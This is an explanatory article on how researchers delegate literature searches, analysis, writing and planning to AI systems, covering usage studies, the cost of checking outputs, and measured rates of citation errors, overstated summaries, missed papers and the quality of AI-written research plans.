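# Delegating research work to AI systems: productivity gains, the cost of checking, and unchecked answers

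## What researchers hand to AI systems, and how often

Researchers now give AI systems a large part of the desk work in a scientific project: looking for a research question, searching the literature, planning the study, writing the grant proposal, analysing the data and drafting the manuscript. Most of these systems are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and answer requests in words, code or formulas. According to OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in January 2026, and they sent it almost 8.4 million messages. That count includes students and engineers as well as working scientists.

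In *Research with AI Agents*, a review article for pathologists, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) described how they used AI to produce the article itself. The argument came out of discussions with colleagues. They wrote the draft themselves, partly as bullet points, then revised some of it in dialogue with a language model and checked each change. They delegated more of the literature search than of any other task. An AI system with access to the web, the medical database PubMed and the full texts of papers searched the field, summarised what it found and supported its assessments with verbatim quotations. In a second pass, it looked for evidence for and against each section of the manuscript. Lotz and Wenzel corrected its occasional mistakes, such as one-sided assessments and wrong author names, and then read every work they cited.

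Researchers can also hand analysis to a model. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model proposed hypotheses about which tissue features might matter and wrote the code to measure them. From those measurements, SPARK could predict microsatellite status, a genetic property of tumours, among other things. However, the model could build its hypotheses only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from a preprocessing step that relied on pathologists' annotations.

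Researchers can also hand planning to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists’ daily workloads* recounts cases from 2025 in which immunologists asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for possible mechanisms behind a result and for experiments to tell them apart. In almost all the cases OpenAI collected that year, people still set the problem and judged the output. Lotz and Wenzel write that applicants are flooding funding programmes with proposals because AI makes them so quick to produce. Laboratory work is the main exception to this delegation, because machines can so far do only part of it.

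### Getting help and delegating

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers one request at a time. The model writes a first step, such as a search query or a short program. Ordinary software runs that step and returns the result, and the model then writes the next one. For a complicated calculation, an agent can write and run a script instead of producing the number directly, which Lotz and Wenzel note reduces errors. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can take a dataset and a research idea, run an analysis, interpret the output and try again.

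Early in 2026, far more researchers had tried chatbots than had taken up agents. Thomas Lyttelton and two colleagues surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). They found that 81% had used AI in their research, while 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often, compared with 4% of education researchers. AI wrote analysis code for 97% of the agent users and 77% of the other AI users, but only a third of all AI users had ever let it draft prose. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so the true rates at the time were probably lower. But the question about agents covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through a desktop app. Use has also had most of a year to grow since then.

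Researchers delegate when they give a model a task and use the result without having done the work themselves. Getting help with their own work is assistance. Agents make delegation easier, but the choice of tool doesn't determine whether a researcher is delegating. When Lotz and Wenzel let a model suggest better wording for a paragraph they had written, they were getting assistance, because they knew what the paragraph should mean and could reject a bad suggestion at a glance. When they had a system search the literature, they were delegating. They did much of that work themselves by reading the papers they cited, but this couldn't reveal a relevant paper the system had missed.

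The form of a request also doesn't show whether the user is delegating work. *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) summarises an OpenAI study of all kinds of ChatGPT users, which sorted messages into "asking" (49%), "doing" (40%) and "expressing" (11%). A "doing" message may not be delegation, since two-thirds of the writing requests were for editing, translating or criticising text, mostly text the user already had. And a biologist who asks which statistical test suits her data, then runs whatever test the model names, has delegated the choice of method by asking a question.

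### What 1,819 scientists asked ChatGPT

The most direct figures on academic science come from OpenAI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 6 November 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji holds posts at both OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor. Every scientist in the sample had enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. OpenAI launched that plan in July with *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), promising 100,000 researchers free access to its best models. The company was therefore studying its own product among people who had applied to use it, which probably inflates the amount of use and the enthusiasm. It is less clear whether this also affects the split between tasks, or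 in which direction.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 580,186 messages date from 20 August to 22 September. Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication made up 26.9%. Each scientist counts equally in these averages, however many messages they sent. Requests for end-to-end autonomous research came to 0.4%, although developers have built agents that run whole studies. Counting messages may understate this kind of use, because one instruction to an agent can set off hours of work, while a scientist working through a difficult paper may send twenty messages in an afternoon.

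About 68% of the scientists also sent ChatGPT at least three messages exploring or refining a research idea. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, classifies those messages by what the scientist supplied. In about 35%, the scientist brought a specific problem for ChatGPT to work on, and in about 36%, an idea to improve. In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that scientists tended to ask ChatGPT for research questions at the exploratory stage, when they were still looking for a direction. When there was already a particular question to develop, the scientist had usually supplied it. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) reported for the newspaper 中国科学报 (*China Science Daily*) that more than a quarter of the sample also used AI to assess manuscripts, a practice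 that many journals restrict or forbid in peer review.

To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI ran an automatic classifier that labelled each message with a research activity, and the team worked from the labels without seeing the messages or ChatGPT's replies. According to 许, outside researchers pointed out that this meant nobody could check the labels by hand. If the classifier tends to label questions like "does this result support my theory?" as reading, the reading share is too high, and outsiders can't test whether this happens. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* notes that earlier usage reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained only aggregate results. Partly for that reason, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own research tools.

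### What a follow-up measures

Liao and colleagues examined whether scientists stay involved after handing a task to an AI system. They counted a follow-up when the next message about a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The average scientist followed up on 31.8% of requests. The rate was highest for writing, at 38%, and was 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request called for more expertise.

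That leaves about two-thirds of requests with no follow-up, which doesn't show that scientists took those answers on trust. If one chemist asks for ten references and finds them all correct after looking each one up, and another pastes the ten into a manuscript unread, neither sends another message about them, so the two cases look identical in the data. Much of the checking in science happens outside the chat, when someone runs the code, opens the cited paper, repeats a derivation on paper or asks a colleague. The count also excludes scientists who follow up in a new conversation, or who move to another topic and return to the error two messages later.

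A follow-up message doesn't show that anyone checked the answer either. "Make it shorter" is a request for revision, and even when a user writes "Are you sure?", the reply is more output from the same model. Verification means finding out whether an output is correct by evidence other than the model's own assurance, and counting messages to the model can't measure that.

The survey that accompanied the message data is more informative on this point, though it covered only 251 of the participants. When asked what made ChatGPT hard to use in their research, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct its output, the most common answer. So researchers do a good deal of checking, but neither the survey nor the messages can establish how much is enough.

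### The same question asked of Claude's users

Anthropic published a parallel study a day earlier. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, and here too the analysts kept only labels. They compared each activity's share of sessions with its share of researchers' working time, and IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports the figures:

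| Activity | Share of working time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

IT之家 also reports that writing and communication make up 32% of Claude sessions, twice their 16% share of working time. Data analysis leads in the Claude data and reading leads in OpenAI's, but one company counted sessions and the other messages, and they defined their categories differently, so the difference may have little to do with the scientists themselves. The small share for ideas is roughly consistent with OpenAI's 68%, because many scientists try out ideas on a model but do so only occasionally.

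The gap in data collection is probably the more important finding. Data collection takes up over a quarter of researchers' time, and much of it happens at a bench, in a clinic or in the field, where a language model can do little to help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that scientists surveyed by Anthropic ranked ideas and data gathering higher in importance to results than those activities' share of use would suggest. If so, saving a lot of time on analysis and writing could leave the slowest parts of a project about as slow as before.

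### Time saved and time spent checking

Such savings are usually expressed as a productivity multiplier, which is the time a piece of work would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. Respondents to OpenAI's survey estimated an average multiplier of 1.9 across eight research activities, for the same amount of work at the same quality. That would mean the work took a little over half as long. They estimated 2.83 for research software and 1.35 for research administration, the lowest of the eight.

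Volunteers reported these figures from memory, and nobody timed the work. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts them because he thinks people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse. Google, DeepMind and MIT have run their own survey. For any such figure, it matters a great deal whether respondents counted the time they spent checking the AI's work.

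The expert time and other resources needed to check a model's output well enough to rely on it are the verification burden. Write T for the hours a task takes without AI, H for the hours spent instructing the model and handling what it returns, and V for the hours of checking and correcting. Then

multiplier = T / (H + V)

If an analysis would take ten hours by hand and one hour with an agent, the multiplier is 10 before checking is counted. Four hours of checking reduce it to 2, and nine reduce it to 1, so the agent saves no time. The hours saved may also be less scarce than the hours spent checking. An agent can save a doctoral student a week but take up an afternoon of the only person in the department who can tell whether the result is right. Some checks also require an experiment.

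Handing a task to an AI system is therefore worthwhile when it saves more time than it takes to make the result trustworthy. This depends largely on whether the result is easy to test. Lotz and Wenzel argue that the gains are greatest where people can specify in advance what a correct result looks like and let a program test for it. SPARK ran each piece of generated code on ten small image tiles, and if the code failed, a second agent could revise it up to three times. This test takes very little effort, but it shows only that the code runs in reasonable time, not that it measures something meaningful about a tumour.

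Checking everything may be impossible when there is no easy test. *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it* (Stevance, 2026) describes a case that doesn't involve language models. Héloïse Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford, looks for exploding stars with the ATLAS sky survey, which photographs the sky every night and uses software to pick out what has changed. Comparing a single night's images by eye would take her a year, so she has to delegate the work and can check only the software or a sample of its output. Laboratories similarly validate their analysers against reference standards and then trust them on later runs. But that works because an analyser does the same job every time. As Lotz and Wenzel point out, a research agent gets a different task with every call, and how to validate such a system is still an open question.

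## Asking a model a scientific question or for the literature

Researchers often begin a project by searching for papers and asking what the field already knows. When they delegate this work to a model, they usually get back fluent text with references. Such an answer is easier to check than a derivation or a program, because publishers and databases keep a record of almost every paper. But it can contain several unrelated kinds of error, and a check that catches one kind will miss the others. For example, a reference may be correct down to the page numbers even though the paper contradicts the sentence that cites it.

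| What goes wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference: the paper does not exist | Search for the exact title |
| Metadata mismatch: the paper exists, but the author, year, link or another detail is wrong | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
| Unsupported claim: the paper is real but does not back the sentence | Open the paper and find the passage |
| Overgeneralised finding: the claim is broader or firmer than the result | Compare who was studied, under what conditions and with what certainty |
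| Missing work: the answer leaves out important papers | See whether it includes papers that certainly belong |
| Different answers to the same question | Ask again in a new conversation and compare |

Software can do most of the first two checks. The next two require someone to read at least part of the paper. Missing work is the hardest to detect, because people tend to ask for a literature search when they don't yet know the literature.

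### The same search by physicists and by AI

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) compared literature searches by people and by AI on eight research projects. The projects included a study of the cosmic environments where merging black holes tend to be found, and a study of when a laser starts to leave debris as it cuts an anti-reflective surface into ceramic.

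For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who had worked on the topic wrote one short paragraph on the background and one on the goal. This expert then searched the literature in the usual way and chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Meanwhile, students who knew physics but not the project put the two paragraphs into a standard prompt. They gave it to three tools from mid-2025, all with web search: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that searches over many steps and writes a cited report. Each tool could return up to 50 papers per project. The experts judged which results were relevant.

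The experts chose 194 references and the tools produced 701:

| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| References produced | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also on the expert's list | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Relevant, but not on the expert's list | 118 | 119 | 157 |
| Irrelevant | 84 (38%) | 20 (13%) | 157 (48%) |

When the experts' lists were merged with each tool's lists, 4.3% of the references were on both for ChatGPT-4o, 5.4% for Deep Research and 2.2% for Gemini. Hell and colleagues also give the irrelevant references as shares of the merged lists, at 21%, 6% and 31% respectively. The percentages in the table are shares of each tool's own output, which is what a user has to sift through.

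The low overlap sounds worse than it is. Hell and colleagues sorted papers into four categories, such as "review" and "recent", and counted a match only when both the title and the category agreed. A paper that an expert filed under "recent" and ChatGPT filed under "highly cited" counted as two different references. The experts had also picked the most important papers, not every relevant one, and they accepted three-quarters of Deep Research's list as relevant additions. So a tool can be quite useful and still overlap very little with an expert. On this evidence, though, it can't replace the expert's search, since even Deep Research returned only 18 of the 194 papers the experts had picked.

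Part of the difference seems to come from how the tools and the experts searched. The tools stayed close to the keywords in the project description, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. For a project on whether a certain type of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, the expert chose only 14 papers but included general work on the underlying field theory, while ChatGPT-4o stuck to cosmology.

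### Checking a list of 50 references

Hell and colleagues then checked the details of 641 AI-generated references, leaving out those the experts had also found and merging duplicates across categories. Their sequence works for any reference list:

1. Look up the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each paper. Crossref, a registry of these identifiers, returns the official record. Compare its title, first author, year and journal with what the model wrote.
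2. If there is no working DOI, open the link, take the DOI from the page it leads to and make the same comparison.
3. If the link is dead as well, search for the title. If the paper turns up, the reference is a metadata mismatch. If nothing turns up, it is a fabrication.

| | All three tools | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References checked | 641 | 196 | 139 | 306 |
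| All details correct | 211 (33%) | 46 (23%) | 108 (78%) | 57 (19%) |
| Metadata mismatch | 408 (64%) | 149 (76%) | 31 (22%) | 228 (75%) |
| Fabricated | 22 (3%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 | 21 (7%) |

At the overall rates, a list of 50 references would contain 16 or 17 correct ones, about 32 with a wrong detail and one or two fabricated ones. A list of 50 from Deep Research would contain about 39 correct references, 11 with a wrong detail and probably no fabricated ones. Someone who knows the field would still have to remove six or seven irrelevant papers from the Deep Research list, or about 24 from a Gemini list of the same length.

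The first author was the detail most often wrong, in 306 of the 399 mismatches that Hell and colleagues could compare field by field. These errors are mostly nuisances, because the reader can still find the paper.

However, the sequence stops as soon as a DOI works, so a reference with an invented title and a real paper's DOI counts as a metadata mismatch rather than a fabrication. In 54 cases the title, first author, year and journal were all wrong. Some of these were probably real papers with another paper's DOI, but others may have been invented. If all 54 were invented, the fabricated share would be about 12% instead of 3%. Anyone checking a list should therefore go on to the title search when the DOI leads to a different paper.

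These results are for models from mid-2025. Hell and colleagues repeated the search for the early-universe project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (version of 2 July 2026). It returned 44 references, four of which the expert had also chosen. None of the other 40 was fabricated or had wrong details. With only 40 references from one project, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the 76% mismatch rate of ChatGPT-4o a year earlier. Hell and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of search tools and more checking, and not to the language model alone. The overlap with the expert's choices didn't improve. ChatGPT-4o had also found four of the expert's 14 papers, and Pro 5.5 was just as biased towards cosmology.

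### Reference errors in other recent models

Other tests from 2026 suggest that the clean result for Pro 5.5 doesn't hold for every model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives fabrication rates for ten models, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which are small, cheap models.

Web access matters a great deal because a model without it has to reconstruct references from its training data. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more than their 2025 predecessors, so the number of fabricated references per answer rose in every pair, and several-fold in three of them. A plausible explanation in the paper is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing sources, and the models keep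 citing when the tools are missing. If so, a user who switches off web search on a new model may be worse off than with an old one.

Models still make citation errors when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference entry for each. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every detail. Most of the remaining details were missing (10.1% of the total), and only 1.8% were invented.

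The models got 92.7% of details right for famous papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Researchers are more likely to need help with the newer papers, where the models are less accurate. Having a small program fetch the official record, and the model revise its entry to match, raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%.

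Links need a separate check, because a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, ten systems each invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may have existed.

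Rao and colleagues then gave models a tool that performs this check and let them correct their own citations. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Another 10–20% of links stayed unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Still, software could now remove most fabricated references before they get into published papers.

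### Whether the cited paper supports the claim

Cited papers often don't support the claims they are cited for. This is a much bigger problem than faulty references, and fixing the references doesn't solve it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited deep research tools and found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2026) found a similar range with newer models. The study had 14 models write cited reports, fetched every cited page and used another model to compare each page with the sentence that cited it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases.

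| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer versions weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 below Opus 4.5. The share of supported claims also fell when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. It dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources when there are too many.

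I would trust the comparisons here more than the absolute scores, because two grading choices push the scores down. The judge failed any claim it was unsure about, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, which some writers would not intend.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined where such errors arise in deep research tools, which often split the job between several agents. One condenses the pages it finds, another writes notes from them, and a main agent assembles the report. The study compared each agent's output with the material it had received in three open-source systems. Agents that summarised a single document did best, making errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of sampled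 sentences.

In AI-Q, the main agent made 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements with no support in its material, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. So a claim may still be true when the cited paper doesn't support it. The agent may have left out the right source, and it can be worth searching for it before deleting the claim.

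Models seem dependable when they read one paper at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers. Their weakness was omission. In 67 instances, GPT-5 left out something the experts had included.

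A researcher can give the model the full text of each important paper and ask for the exact passage behind each claim, much as Lotz and Wenzel did for their review article. Searching the paper for the quotation then takes a few seconds. This check won't reveal a limitation stated two pages later, and many of the subtler errors come from missing such limitations.

### Summaries that claim too much

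An overgeneralised finding is hard to notice because the paper supports part of the claim. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

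In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models, using 4,900 summaries. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries.

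The definition of overgeneralising is strict enough to include changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many scientists would let pass. But a doctor could act on the overgeneralisation about dulaglutide.

The problem persists in models from 2026, though to very different degrees. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted the main conclusions from research reports and had one agent look for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another for evidence that limited or contradicted each conclusion. A third model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions, across four sets of questions, was:

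| System | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

In one example, a report cited papers showing that three techniques could each make a model cheaper to run in certain settings. The report concluded that combining them would let models grow enormously without becoming slower, which none of the papers had tested. Questions about which of two approaches is more promising also seemed to lead to overstatement, because the model has to pick a side and tends to drop the qualifications.

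The exact percentages depend on a fairly subjective score. When the model rated a conclusion as materially overstated, a human annotator agreed 62% of the time, and two annotators gave the same score to only 58% of conclusions.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found a likely cause of the overstated conclusions. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results, which for Luna were typically about 600 characters long, rarely enough to include a study's limitations. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone had a much smaller effect.

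This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralising. Their study used older models and a vaguer instruction, either of which could explain the difference. In any case, giving a model the full text and a specific instruction about scope works better than a general request for accuracy.

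### Papers the search doesn't find

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, from November 2026, measures what AI tools leave out, rather than the errors in what they write. It gave five current tools a search for which 102 relevant articles were already known, many of them in meteorology journals. OpenAI's tools did best, with Codex finding 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research 40. Gemini Deep Research found 16, Claude Code 15 and the web version of Claude 7. All five together found 57. Some of the other 45 may be among 19 articles that Gemini counted but didn't name. The tools also favoured recent work, together finding 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of the older ones.

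Medicine offers a cleaner test, because Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes lists of the studies its experts included in each review. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.5 found an average of 63% of these studies per answer, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. The reviews already existed, so the chatbots may have come across the lists. A question that nobody has reviewed could well be harder.

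The best way to check whether a literature search is complete is to list some papers that certainly belong, leave them out of the prompt, and count how many the tool finds. If it finds six out of ten, it is probably missing at least 40% of the other relevant papers, because the papers a newcomer knows about tend to be the easiest to find. The researcher can also follow the citations in the papers the tool found.

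Running the search again also helps, because the results vary. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compared lists from repeated runs of the same prompt, dividing the number of papers two lists shared by the number of distinct papers across both. This overlap averaged 31% for ChatGPT's deep research tool, 23% for Claude's and 9% for Gemini's. For two lists of 20 papers, 31% means about nine in common and 9% means about three.

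In the Cochrane test a year later, the same measure was 80% for ChatGPT 5.5, 61% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. That test counted only the studies that Cochrane had included and asked narrower questions, so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to progress. Agreement also doesn't mean that a list is complete, because a tool that misses the same older papers every time will look perfectly consistent.

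### Asking whether a hypothesis is true

Researchers sometimes ask a model whether something is true instead of consulting the literature. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unstable Intelligence* with 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, ten times with the same prompt, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, using GPT-3.5, and 80% of the time in mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini. GPT-3.5 was already old by then and GPT-5 mini is a small model, so neither result describes the best models of its time, let alone those of late 2026.

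Cicek and colleagues then corrected for guessing. A coin toss would get half of the true-or-false questions right, so they asked how much of the distance from 50% to 100% the model had covered:

(80% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 60%

This 60% is on a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means perfection, so a student who got 80% on the same test would also score 60%. Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* compared the figure to a low D, but it isn't an exam mark.

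Comparing GPT-5 mini with a coin toss is too generous anyway, because most of the hypotheses were true. The model recognised only 16.4% of those that the articles had failed to support. Even if it judged every supported hypothesis correctly, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for its overall accuracy to reach 80%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, and GPT-5 mini beat it by four percentage points at most.

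Bayes' rule shows how little an endorsement from such a model is worth. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone asks the model, a the share of true hypotheses that it endorses and b the share of false ones that it endorses. Then

P(true, given an endorsement) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here b, the share of false hypotheses the model endorses, is 1 − 0.164 = 0.836. The paper doesn't give a, the share of true ones it endorses, so suppose for illustration that a is 95% and that half of the hypotheses are true. Out of 100 hypotheses, the model would endorse about 47 of the 50 true ones and 42 of the 50 false ones. The probability that an endorsed hypothesis is true is then 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.418), or 53%, up three points from 50%. For a hypothesis with a prior probability of 20%, an endorsement raises it to 22%. Even if the model endorsed every true hypothesis, the 53%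 would rise only to 54%.

A rejection would be more useful. Under the same assumptions, the model rejects about eight false hypotheses and two or three true ones, so a rejected hypothesis has a 77% chance of being false. But this figure depends heavily on the assumed 95%.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't help much. It exposes unstable answers, which is why Cicek and colleagues recommend it, but it doesn't reveal consistent errors. Across ten repetitions, GPT-5 mini was always right for 72.9% of the hypotheses, inconsistent for about 13%, and always wrong for 13.9%. Ten identical answers are therefore far from ten independent pieces of evidence. Submitting the opposite hypothesis in a new conversation is more useful. If the model endorses both hypotheses, the researcher can ignore both answers.

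There are two reasons not to apply these numbers to current models. First, some of GPT-5 mini's "errors" may have been correct, because a true hypothesis can fail when the study is too small to detect the effect. Second, larger and newer models answer far more science questions correctly. In *SciPredict* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 94–95% of background questions in the natural sciences correctly, against 72% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. However, those questions cover established knowledge, so the high scores may not carry over to judging new hypotheses. A researcher who wants to rely on a model's judgments can estimate a and b by testing it on a few dozen recent hypotheses from the same field, including many that failed.

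## Planning a research project with a model

Researchers can bring their own question and have a model plan the steps for answering it, or they can have the model propose hypotheses and then decide themselves which to test. The first approach is more common, judging by OpenAI's message data.

A plan is easier to check when the researcher chose the question. The researcher already knows what the project is meant to find out, and has to judge whether the methods can answer the question, whether the data and equipment are available, and whether the timeline is realistic. If the hypothesis comes from the model, the researcher must also search the literature to find out whether it is new. A search that misses many relevant papers can't establish that the hypothesis is new.

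### Eight projects planned by physicists and by models

In July 2026, Hell and colleagues, the physicists who had compared literature searches, published a companion study on planning. Jia Liu of the Kavli IPMU, a research institute in Japan, was the lead author this time. The study used the same eight projects and the same paragraphs on their background and goals. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan from these paragraphs without AI. A student from outside the field again prompted the models, this time ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The study produced 32 plans, eight by people and 24 by models.

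Every plan had to describe the method in at most five steps and under 300 words, with an approximate time for each step. The students used the model versions available to them between June and September 2025, typically GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and took the first answer without asking for changes. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans so that typos wouldn't reveal which plans people had written.

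Four faculty members or senior postdocs then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They rated each plan's clarity, methods, tool and resource planning, and feasibility, which included the timeline and risks. In mid-2026, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the same plans with the same rubric.

| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
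|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the three models | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers gave the human and AI plans nearly the same scores. The AI reviewers agreed with them about the human plans but scored the AI plans about one point higher.

The tie among the human reviewers is a rough result, because the four reviewers often disagreed and the average score of the eight human plans is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction (the scores had a standard deviation of 0.59). The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. The models did best where the human plan was weak, especially in the project on merging black holes, whose human plan scored 2.4.

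Hell and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score of the human plan and the models' lead over it. Much of this correlation results from how they calculate the lead, which is the models' score minus the same human score. If the AI plans had all scored the same, the correlation would have been −1. The figure therefore suggests that the AI plans varied much less in quality than the human ones. If so, a model is most useful for planning when the person would otherwise have written a poor plan.

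### What the prompt left out

The physicist's plan for the project on what drove the rapid expansion of the early universe totals 12–16 weeks. DeepSeek's totals 12 months, Claude's 15 and ChatGPT's 20, including five for dealing with risks and publicising the results. ChatGPT's and Claude's plans also include a comparison with satellite data, which wasn't in the project's stated goal.

These timelines look absurd next to the physicist's, but the physicist's plan describes the project as an internship, and the prompt didn't mention an internship, a deadline or who would do the work. Anyone who delegates a plan should state who will carry it out, how much time they have, which data, instruments and computers they can use, and what the group has already tried. Without these details, a model will tend to plan for a generic research group.

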